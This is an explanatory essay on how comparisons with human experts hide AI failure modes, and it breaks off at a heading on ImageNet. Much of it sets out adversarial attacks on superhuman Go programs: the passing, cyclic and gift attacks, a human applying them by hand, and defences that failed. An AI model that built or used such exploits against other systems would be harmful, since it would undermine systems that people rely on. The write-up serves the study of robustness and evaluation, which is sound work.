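# Human comparisons in AI evaluation and the failures they hide

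## What it means to say that an AI system matches human experts

AI evaluation measures what AI systems can do and how well they do it, often by comparing them with people. Developers give a program the bar exam, set it against a champion at a board game, or have professionals judge its work beside a colleague's. They then describe the program as performing "at human level" or "better than experts". Readers tend to infer more from such a description than a score. Someone who hears that a program has passed the bar exam may also expect it to avoid mistakes that no lawyer would make. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how the program fails, which a comparison of scores may not show.

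### Basic terms

A *benchmark* is a collection of test items used to evaluate one capability. A *test item* is a single question or problem, such as this one: Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, so how many does he have? The benchmark GSM8K consists of more than eight thousand elementary-school word problems, according to Melanie Mitchell's *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026).

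A *failure mode* is a recurring way in which a system goes wrong, described by its trigger and its result. In 2025, researchers at Apple reported that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems of this kind when they added irrelevant details, such as that five of Sunday's kiwis were a little small. The trigger here is the irrelevant detail, and the result is a wrong total. If people who can solve the original problem would almost always solve the altered one too, this is a *non-human failure*. Applying that label with confidence requires testing people on the altered problems as well, even if those problems look easy.

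A *human baseline* is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test, used as the standard for judging an AI system. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes using a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They would do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations of AI models, says developers should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and any important difference between the test they took and the one the model took.

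These details can change the meaning of a result completely. Researchers who train programs to play Atari video games usually report a normalised score:

100 × (program's score − random player's score) / (human baseline − random player's score)

Atari scores are often reported on a scale where random play gets 0 percent and the human baseline gets 100 percent. But the usual baseline came from a beginner, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019). Rainbow, a well-known program of the time, had a median of about 200 percent across the games, well above the baseline but far below the human world records, which had a median of about 4,400 percent.

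*Superhuman* should mean scoring above the best people on a stated measure under stated conditions. A chess program that beats every leading grandmaster at tournament time limits is superhuman at tournament chess, but this doesn't show that it is superhuman under other conditions. Even this narrow claim is hard to establish from a sample because, as Burnell and colleagues note, it is difficult to estimate the uncertainty of a maximum. They use the 99th percentile of their sample instead, and would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from it. In language research, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) traced claims of superhuman understanding to benchmarks whose flaws favoured the systems or made the comparison unfair. It concluded that there was no good evidence for or against the claims. Models have changed greatly since then, but comparing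 them with people still requires fair conditions.

*Average-case performance* is how well a system does on typical inputs, and *worst-case performance* is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst. A program that handles 99 equally common kinds of request perfectly and always fails on the hundredth has an average of 99 percent and a worst case of zero. Ordinary users get something close to the average, but an opponent who can choose the inputs gets the worst case, which is how much weaker players beat superhuman Go programs.

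### From the imitation game to professional work

In the *competitor frame*, an AI system is evaluated as a rival to a human expert, and a higher score counts as a win. Histories of this frame usually start with *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), although the test it proposed was a different kind of contest. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Then a machine takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before, and guessed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of answering correctly after five minutes.

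To do well in Turing's imitation game, a machine has to resemble a human, including in its weaknesses. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness is asked to add 34957 and 70764, pauses for about thirty seconds and replies 105621. The correct answer is 105721. A machine that always gave the correct sum at once would soon give itself away. Turing also considered the objection that machines might do something that should be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble us if a machine can play the game well. That reply is fair if the question is whether success would be good evidence of thinking, but it doesn't help someone who has a successful machine and wants to know where it will go wrong.

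Near the end of the paper, Turing hoped that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", and mentioned chess as a possible place to start. Researchers took up chess, and in May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 over six games, having lost to him the year before. According to IBM's own history, *Deep Blue*, chess had long seemed an ideal test of whether a computer could rival the human brain. But unlike Turing's test, the match did not measure how closely the machine resembled a person. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, which no person does, and the result did not depend on whether its errors resembled a grandmaster's.

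In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world Go titles, four games to one. Lee won only the fourth game, with a move that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, according to *AlphaGo*, an account by the system's developer, Google DeepMind. AlphaGo also received a 9 dan professional ranking, the highest there is and the first for a computer. People who see a human credential like this are likely to assume that its holder has whatever human holders have in common.

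Human-level exam results suggest even more strongly that a system has human-level abilities elsewhere, because exams are meant to show what a candidate can do outside them. GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, reached or passed human level on the Uniform Bar Exam, the law school admission test and the SAT. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) warns against concluding that GPT-4 could practise law as well as a person could. It argues that the exams are informative about people because people's scores correlate with their other abilities.

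More recent evaluations have moved from exams to samples of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by people and by models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes each outcome as a win, a tie or a loss for the model against the human baseline. The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. Later models have passed 50 percent, and the best has reached roughly 74 percent.

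GDPval is much closer to working life than a bar exam, and its blind grading is a strength. But it still compares one model with one person. Each task comes with its full context, the model gets one attempt, and the benchmark excludes work that depends on communication between people or on extensive tacit knowledge.

### Criticism of the solo contest

Machine learning researchers conventionally call a problem solved when the best system, working alone, passes a human baseline. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that this convention misdirects the field. Because benchmarks shape what developers build, the paper argues, comparing systems working alone with people working alone will tend to produce substitutes for people. It will also lead developers to neglect abilities that the comparison doesn't reward, such as asking a clarifying question,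 admitting uncertainty or adapting to what a partner already knows. The paper cites a 2021 finding by Bansal and colleagues that making a system more accurate on its own can make the team of person and system less useful, since people find it harder to predict a highly complex model. It proposes measuring what people achieve together with AI. *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) made a similar case for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task jointly.

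Most of this concerns the direction of AI development and is compatible with thinking that solo contests measure solo performance well. Kulveit and colleagues would keep standalone tests, which they write that a self-driving car plainly needs. Their plan uses cheap standalone benchmarks for basic screening, simulated partners for quick iteration on collaboration, and tests with real participants for systems close to deployment. They object that the field treats standalone performance as the only question worth asking. The finding by Bansal and colleagues does bear on failures, however, because the damage an error does depends partly on whether the person working with the system can see it coming, and two systems with equal scores may differ a lot in how predictable their errors are.

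In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) identify five assumptions that researchers carry over from people to large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). One is that model capabilities "should be measured in human-like ways". They argue that tests written for people may measure the overlap between human and machine abilities and miss failure modes specific to the models, and they suggest designing tests around how the models work.

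They also tried to measure how common human-like descriptions of technology have become. Their tool hides the name of the technology in a sentence ("the model", for instance) and uses a small language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

A = log [ (P(he) + P(she)) / P(it) ]

and it is above zero when a human pronoun is the likelier fit. An abstract counted as anthropomorphic if at least one of its sentences scored above zero. Among 158,847 computer science abstracts that mention a system, network or model, the share rose from 34 percent in January 2023 to 40 percent in December 2024. Among papers about LLMs it rose from just over 40 percent to 48 percent. In an archive of computational linguistics papers it went from 5 percent in 2007 to 11 percent in 2022.

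These figures measure wording, not the quality of the evaluations. An abstract can be counted because of a single sentence. A paper whose abstract says a model "struggles" may report a carefully controlled experiment, and one written in purely mechanical terms may rely on a bar exam score. Ibrahim and Cheng treat the vocabulary as a sign of a wider way of thinking, and they may well be right, but their case against human-like measurement rests on the separate studies of model failures that they cite. They credit human analogies with several advances and want researchers to use other approaches alongside them.

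### The inference from score to reliability

When people rely on a human-level score, they are usually making an argument of this form:

1. The system scores at least as well as experts on a test.
2. Experts with that score rarely fail badly on related tasks.
3. The system's failures follow the same distribution as an expert's.
4. So the system rarely fails badly on related tasks.

"Related tasks" are the tasks that give people a reason to care about the test, such as advising clients in the case of the bar exam. Here, two sets of failures follow the same distribution if they are about equally frequent, occur on the same sorts of input and are about equally serious.

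Premise 1 reports a measurement. Premise 2 is a generalisation about people, and it is reasonable for many professional exams because people who can do one thing can often do similar things. Neither premise connects the system's score to its behaviour outside the test. If S is an expert-level score and F is a bad failure on a related task, premise 2 means that P(F | S, person), the probability that a person with that score fails badly, is small. The conclusion is that P(F | S, system) is small. These are different quantities, and only premise 3 allows one to be substituted for the other.

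A program that had memorised the exam would satisfy premise 1 without establishing premise 2, and it might be unable to help a real client. Mitchell describes a less extreme real case. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones, which strongly suggests that the earlier problems were in the data. Mitchell observes that human exams rest on the unstated assumption that the candidate has not memorised large parts of the internet. Mitchell also holds that the link between one skill and similar skills, which makes premise 2 plausible, does not carry over to current AI systems.

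The score alone cannot support premise 3. Suppose an expert and a program each answer 90 questions out of 100 correctly. There are about 17 trillion ways to miss ten questions out of a hundred, all giving the same score. The expert may have missed the ten most obscure questions and the program the ten easiest. A list of the missed questions would be more informative than the score, but it would still cover only the questions on the test, and premise 3 is also about related tasks. Supporting it requires trials on those tasks, item-by-item comparisons of human and machine errors, or an understanding of how the system arrives at its answers.

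Premise 3 is somewhat stronger than the argument requires. It would be enough for the system's bad failures to be no more frequent than an expert's, however odd they are. So showing that a system fails in strange ways removes the support for the conclusion but leaves open whether it is true. Testing the system on the work it will do can also establish the conclusion directly, without any human comparison. Burnell and colleagues, whose framework consists entirely of comparisons with people, call such tests "absolutely critical" before deployment. Even a true conclusion would concern the average case, so it would offer little reassurance if someone were searching for the rare failures.

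### Different, hidden and harmful failures

Discussions of strange AI errors often fail to separate three questions: whether a system's failures differ from human ones, whether the test would reveal them, and whether they matter in use. The answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

In the GDPval study, more than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. A professional who looked over such a file before sending it would be unlikely to leave them in. The test revealed this failure because the graders opened the files. Patwardhan and colleagues easily eliminated the squares with a prompt that told the model, among other things, to check its pages as images.

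Mitchell recounts a 2018 case in which a neural network learned to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. The network was highly accurate, but it was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler, which is not how any dermatologist reasons. Rulers had appeared more often beside malignant lesions in the training images. If the test images come from the same collection, the rulers raise the network's score, and a comparison with doctors on those images would make the flaw look like skill. The flaw would start to cause harm in a clinic that photographs every lesion with a ruler, or none.

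Familiar errors can do as much harm as strange ones. All the models in the GDPval study sometimes miscalculated, as accountants do, and a wrong figure in a budget harms the client equally whether a person or a model wrote it. A strange error may also never come up in use. The error over the irrelevant kiwis would be a serious problem in a program that tutors children, whose questions are full of stray detail, but not in one that only receives numbers from a form.

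## Exploitability, and how superhuman Go programs lose to weak opponents

The best-studied case of excellent average performance combined with terrible worst-case performance comes from the board game Go. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program that won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo, which normally plays far better than any person. Their program plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs. KataGo's results against experts are outstanding, but it would be wrong to infer from them that it fails the way an expert does.

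### Go, KataGo and visits

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 points. Adjacent stones of one colour form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group *captures* it and removes its stones. A group is *dead* if its owner can no longer prevent its capture, even while it is still on the board. Players may pass their turn, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores points for the area they control, White receives extra points for moving second (6.5 in these experiments), and the player with more points wins.

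KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu created and published in 2019. It was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang and colleagues attacked it. Its neural network has two main outputs for a given position: a *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible next move, and a *value*, which estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can play directly from its policy, but it usually searches first.

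The search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. Each time, it walks down from the current position until it leaves the existing tree, and adds the position it has reached. At a position x where it is KataGo's turn, the walk follows the move c with the highest value of

Q(c) + α · P(c) · √(N(x) − 1) / (1 + N(c))

Q(c) is the average of the network's winning estimates for the positions explored so far after c. P(c) is the probability the policy gives c, N is the number of explored positions in a branch, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the policy rates highly but the search has hardly examined. On the opponent's turns, the walk follows the replies that look worst for KataGo, with a similar allowance for unexplored ones. KataGo then tends to play the move it has explored most.

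Each step in this process is a *visit*, and one visit per move means no search. More visits make KataGo stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and becomes superhuman at about 128 visits.

KataGo learns by *self-play*, or playing games against itself. Training adjusts the policy to match the search's choice of moves, and the value output to predict who won. The improved network then makes the next search better. Wang and colleagues estimate that the network they attacked had learned from about 57 million games and taken at least 15,881 GPU-days to train. A GPU-day here is one day of computation on a V100, a chip used to train neural networks.

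### Exploitability and the limits of self-play

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play by both sides gives a fixed average result, called the *value* of the game. The *exploitability* of a fixed strategy s is how much the best possible opponent gains beyond that value:

exploitability(s) = max over t of u(t, s) − v

Here u(t, s) is the average payoff to an opponent who uses strategy t against s, and v is the value of the game to that opponent.

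In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the value of the game is 0. Someone who plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, has an exploitability of 0.25, because an opponent who always plays paper will win half the rounds, lose a quarter and tie the rest. Playing all three equally often has an exploitability of 0, but it only breaks even against a player who always chooses rock. Always playing paper beats that player every time, although its own exploitability is 1, the maximum. So a strategy can do extremely well against the opponents it usually meets and still be as exploitable as possible.

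Nobody can calculate exploitability exactly for Go, which has around 10¹⁷² possible states. But if an opponent beats a program, its win rate gives a minimum for the program's exploitability. When the players alternate colours, perfect play gives each of them half the games, so an opponent that wins 97 percent shows that the program's exploitability is at least 47 percentage points out of a possible 50.

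Real self-play training isn't guaranteed to remove weaknesses like this, though there was some reason to expect it to. A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, which profits from any mistake it can find, and Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably converge to an unexploitable strategy. But a rock-paper-scissors program that learns only to beat its latest version could go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock forever, beating the previous version each time without improving.

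Self-play can also go wrong when both sides misjudge the same rare kind of position, because neither learns to steer towards it and few games end in a way that would correct the mistake. Go was expected to be relatively safe from these problems. Wang and colleagues cite a 2020 argument by Czarnecki and others that in real games like Go, cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A become rarer as skill increases.

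### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues called their attacking program the *adversary*. Like any other player, it could only place stones or pass. During training it could run KataGo's network on any position and see the outputs, but it had no access to the network's weights. KataGo's network was frozen, so it could not learn from its losses. Anyone with a copy of a Go program can set up the same conditions.

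The adversary started from a small network with random weights. It played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, because learning from KataGo's would have taught it to imitate KataGo. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A random player loses every game to a strong one and learns little about what works, so training began with early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, it moved on to a later version or one that searched more.

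The first successful attack took 20.4 GPU-days, or 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute, and won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo without search. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, most of which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer scoring rules used, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its final move, it predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it would have lost by about 86 if the adversary passed next.

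KataGo's pass is a poor example of a non-human failure. Human players usually agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting, and by that convention KataGo was winning and could reasonably pass. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo had trained under the computer rules and was set to use them, with its optional human-style features turned off. That makes the pass a mistake, but a person used to ordinary scoring could easily make it too. A little search also prevents it. The attack's win rate fell to 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits, and it stopped working by 32 visits.

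Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it still had useful moves, and the passing adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. They repeated the training against this version and got a very different attack. The new adversary induces KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, surrounds the ring and captures it. They called this program the cyclic adversary. It took about 2,223 GPU-days to train, or 14 percent of KataGo's compute, though an earlier version that had used 7.6 percent already won 94 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The finished adversary, which used 600 visits of its own per move, had these results:

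| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search), patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough, since 50 games leave a 95 percent confidence interval of about 58 to 84 percent around the 72 percent figure. Even 58 percent is far too high for an opponent that cannot play Go well. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

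Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, analyzed a typical game. The adversary played weak moves from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began to build a small square of four stones that any player would consider dead. KataGo's stones formed a ring around the square, and from move 74 the adversary slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo could have saved the ring and the game at any point before move 189, but it didn't play the necessary moves. Pelrine judged that any person of KataGo's normal strength would find them trivial, and that even someone who had played for a few months might see them. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 percent until late in the game and then collapses, often a single move before the capture.

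The ring itself seems to be the trigger. In one position from a real game, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone to break the ring. This changed the score by at most one point and didn't affect which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or what the best next moves were. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions completely differently.

More search helps only up to a point, because the same network judges the positions the search reaches. If the network misjudges all of them, examining more helps little until the search reaches the capture. Pelrine selected ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, KataGo found a correct move in eight of them. But the adversary also adapted, and in games it won against a version of KataGo with far more search, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last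 chance to escape, compared with 6.4 moves in games against less search. In five positions from games against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move at a billion visits.

### Other programs, and people who use the attack

To test whether the attack depended on some peculiarity of KataGo's network, Wang and colleagues tried the cyclic adversary, without further training, on two other programs that they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 percent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 percent) against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves.

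Pelrine studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without help from a computer. The target was JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo that had no connection to the researchers and was the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. Pelrine also won after giving the program three, five and nine *handicap stones*, which are free moves at the start of the game. A human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was using 100,000 visits. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several programs, including the closed-source FineArt.

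In these games, Pelrine followed a plan that one person can explain to another: build a small group as bait, let the program surround it, then surround the program's stones, and keep enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. The attack therefore does not depend on finding an exact sequence of moves that makes KataGo's network fail.

### Intransitivity and Elo ratings

KataGo beats professionals and the cyclic adversary beats KataGo, but the adversary is a bad player. Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The passing adversary did even worse, losing to Wang by 253.5 and 314.5 points according to *Human games*, a page of game records on the project's website. The team also let the public play the cyclic adversary on KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

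"Taller than" is a *transitive* relation, meaning that if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Cem, then Ann is taller than Cem. "Usually beats" is not transitive here, because amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this pattern, because an adversary that beat everyone might simply have been a better Go player. One that beats KataGo but loses to beginners must be exploiting something specific to KataGo.

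Rating systems assume that this doesn't happen. The Elo system, which chess and Go players use, gives each player a single number R and predicts results from the difference between two numbers. The expected share of wins for player A against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about 1 game in 11. Suppose KataGo is rated 4,500, which is Wang and colleagues' estimate for 512 visits, and the adversary is rated 2,200. The adversary's rating is only illustrative, and it is generous, since a weak professional is rated about 2,700 on the same scale. A gap of 2,300 points gives odds of 10^5.75 to 1, so the adversary should win about 2 games in a million. At 4,096 visits, where KataGo is even stronger, the adversary won 97 percent of the time.

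Changing the ratings can't solve this. For the formula to predict a 97 percent win rate, the adversary would need a rating about 600 points above KataGo's. An amateur who usually beats the adversary would need a still higher rating, which would make the amateur a clear favourite against KataGo. No set of ratings can fit all three results, because each winner would need a higher rating than the loser, which is impossible when the results form a cycle.

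Elo ratings are useful for predicting games between players who are just trying to play well. The estimate that KataGo is superhuman depends on them. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four top-30 professionals, and comparisons between programs connect its strength to KataGo's. This estimate assumes transitivity, but in these games neither side was searching for the other's blind spot.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post written in response to these results, goes further and argues that the best programs are probably not superhuman, since strong players can beat them by using the exploit. That is right if a superhuman program must beat every person who tries, but KataGo remains superhuman at ordinary Go in the narrower sense defined earlier.

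### Three attempts at a defence

Once people understood the attack, it looked easy to fix, since an expert can tell a novice how to avoid it. Go also has exact rules and few legal moves compared with the possible inputs to a vision or language model, and KataGo is much better than it needs to be to beat people. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences under these favourable conditions. They ran a new attack against each defended program, because a defence that stops only the old attack is of little use when opponents can look for another.

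Wu had already begun using one of the defences in December 2022, starting about 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games from hand-selected positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo learned to deal with the original adversary, which at one stage lost all 50 games against a defended version of KataGo, even though that version used just 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against a version from May 2023. Tseng and colleagues found that versions from December 2023 and May 2024 were also vulnerable, despite having more than twice as much of this defensive training.

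They also discovered an attack without a ring, which they called the gift attack. KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. But the adversary has arranged the board so that the recapture would break Go's rule against repeating an earlier board position. As a result, a group of the adversary's stones that had been dead survives. The mistake is odd because KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives an input marking the moves the rule forbids.

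The second defence was an arms race. Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against the adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and continued for nine rounds. In the defender's training, 18 percent of games were against the latest adversary and the rest were ordinary self-play. With a moderate amount of search, each new defender won more than 95 percent of games against the adversary it had trained on, but the next adversary usually found a variation that worked. People could barely tell some of these variations apart, and found them about equally easy to defend against. The training also made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play, and the original version won 66 percent of its games against the final defender.

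For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a different type of network from KataGo's. KataGo uses a *convolutional* network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The new program uses a *vision transformer*, in which the calculation for one part of the board can draw directly on any other part. It was slower to train and weaker than KataGo for the same amount of computing, but it won two of three games against professionals and reached roughly the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

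The table gives results from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues for attacks on defended programs. The compute column compares the total compute used to train the attacker, including any earlier adversary it was built from, with the compute used to train the defended program.

| Defended program | Attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's compute, as share of defender's | Attacker's win rate |
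|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 13% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from the final round | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
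| After nine rounds | cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds | same attacker | 4,096 | 5% | 4% |
| Vision transformer | original cyclic | 512 | 393% | 2.5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic, trained further | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

By the same accounting, the original attack used 10 percent as much compute as training KataGo did. Wang and colleagues reported 14 percent, using a lower estimate of KataGo's training compute.

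The defences still reduced attackers' win rates against KataGo at high visits to well below the original 97 percent, and the low-compute attack on the nine-round defender almost stopped working when the defender searched more. Defending against any one known attack also took relatively little compute. Within the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone can find the attacks with less compute.

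The transformer figures call for more caution than the rest because that program had only 563 GPU-days of training, and its attacker used several times more compute than that. They show that the vulnerability exists, but not that an attacker could exploit a fully trained transformer with little compute. All of the results are also for specific versions of the programs. The newest KataGo network in the study dates from May 2024, so the win rates may not apply to the KataGo of 2026.

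### What might cause the blind spot

Wu suggested that the convolutional design caused the vulnerability because the network learns a local method for working out whether a group is alive, which fails on larger groups. The idea was plausible because all the vulnerable programs with public designs used convolutional networks.

The transformer result shows that a program can have the weakness without using a convolutional network. The weakness probably has the same cause in both kinds of program, because the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, still won 2.5 percent of its games against this one. A player that weak should otherwise have won almost none. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the weakness.

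They consider self-play a likely remaining cause. In self-play, a program's only opponent has the same strength and evaluates positions the same way. The program may therefore learn a method that works for nearly every group in its games but fails on rings, and training may never expose the failure. This explanation fits the evidence, but they reached it mainly by eliminating an alternative, and they say the cause could also be deep learning more generally. A direct test would keep the network and change the training, for example by using a varied population of opponents, which both teams suggest for future work.

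KataGo was trained on many hand-picked examples of rings, but it still failed on rings of a slightly different shape. So a lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation. The network also seems to learn something narrower from the examples than a person would.

### Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. This was a traditional contest, and its implications are very different from those of Pelrine's wins.

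Shin had a two-stone handicap against KataGo. Before the match, Shin said that winning an even game against AI was now impossible, that three stones would probably favour the human, and that two seemed worth trying (이, 2026, *2점 깔고 도전합니다*). Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 (2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*), KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, and the two stones were worth about 17 points. Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points. Shin won the third by 11.5 points after 221 moves (강, 2026, *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'*).

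The conditions announced before the match do not mention the cyclic attack, and it is unclear whether the full rules barred it. The accounts of Shin's wins describe a different way of winning. In the second game, Shin chose a long standard opening sequence that used up much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up, and then defended the lead, according to 羊城晚报. The third game had no fierce fighting in the middle, and the players mostly competed for territory, according to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). In the cyclic attack, by contrast, the attacker lets KataGo build a huge lead and then wins everything back by capturing one group.

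PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, published that September, gave Shin a distinction that makes sense for formal matches in which both players are trying to play good Go. Years earlier, Pelrine had won 14 of 15 informal games against a version of KataGo, and had also beaten it after giving it nine stones. Pelrine is a much weaker player than Shin, the world's best, who needed two stones from KataGo. The versions, time limits and hardware were different, so the gap between the two results can't be measured exactly, but no plausible difference in conditions would explain one that large. Shin's match measured how well KataGo plays against strong ordinary Go, and its three games could easily have passed without a ring forming on the board.

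### Would a frozen person be exploitable too?

One objection is that people might also lose to something like the cyclic attack if they were tested as KataGo was. The adversary played about a million games against a frozen copy of KataGo and consulted KataGo's network throughout. Nobody has done this to a person. If someone could reset a Go champion's memory after every game and test a million strategies, they would surely find some that worked far better than they should. On this view, it is unfair to compare KataGo's worst case with a champion's average case.

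People do not play perfect Go, so every human player has an exploitability above zero, and nobody knows how large it is. The attack on KataGo was hard to find. Players had used the program for years as a training partner and analysis tool, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited this weakness. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that KataGo is more exploitable than a human champion would be if attacked the same way.

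The games that people played by hand partly answer the objection, because they show that using the strategy doesn't require the million games it took to discover it. Pelrine beat JBXKata005 without training anything against it, and other people used the strategy on programs whose networks they could not inspect. The program's inability to learn between games is also normal rather than a handicap the researchers imposed, since people usually run a fixed version of a Go program. A human champion who lost a large ring-shaped group this way would presumably watch for the strategy in the next game.

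Tseng and colleagues call a system *human-robust* in a given environment if there are no points at which a person of ordinary skill could take over some decisions and consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person takes over, so the person needn't predict where the system will fail, and it doesn't matter how anyone found the weakness. But the person must choose moves without hindsight, and lucky guesses don't count.

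KataGo does not meet this standard. In the cyclic attacks that Tseng and colleagues illustrate, the person could capture the small group inside the ring before the adversary captures the ring. Against the gift attack, the person would decline to give away the two stones. Tseng and colleagues judge that an amateur could make the right decisions almost every time. The test is whether an ordinary player shown the position would make the same mistake, so it doesn't matter whether the position came from a million training games or from a single unlucky one.

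That judgement comes mainly from expert analysis. Nobody gave a sample of amateurs these positions and counted the correct replies. The public games on KGS support it indirectly, since opponents of modest ability regularly beat the adversary. In those games, however, the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of its human opponents' moves. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of those opponents would have helped much, because their adversaries often failed to transfer even between versions of KataGo.

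The criterion is also one-sided. KataGo could take over from a professional at many points in an ordinary game and get a better result, so professionals would fail the reversed test. The criterion identifies mistakes that people would avoid, but it doesn't rank people and programs overall. A search against the frozen champion would show the same kind of weakness as KataGo's only if it found winning positions that the champion repeatedly lost by missing something a beginner could see.

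## Error consistency between people and vision models

An *image classifier* is a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Comparing people with classifiers reveals more than a Go match between a person and a program, which ends in a single win or loss, because both can label the same thousands of pictures and researchers can check which ones each got wrong. One of the best-known claims that machines had overtaken people was made about image classifiers in 2015.

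### The ImageNet human baseline

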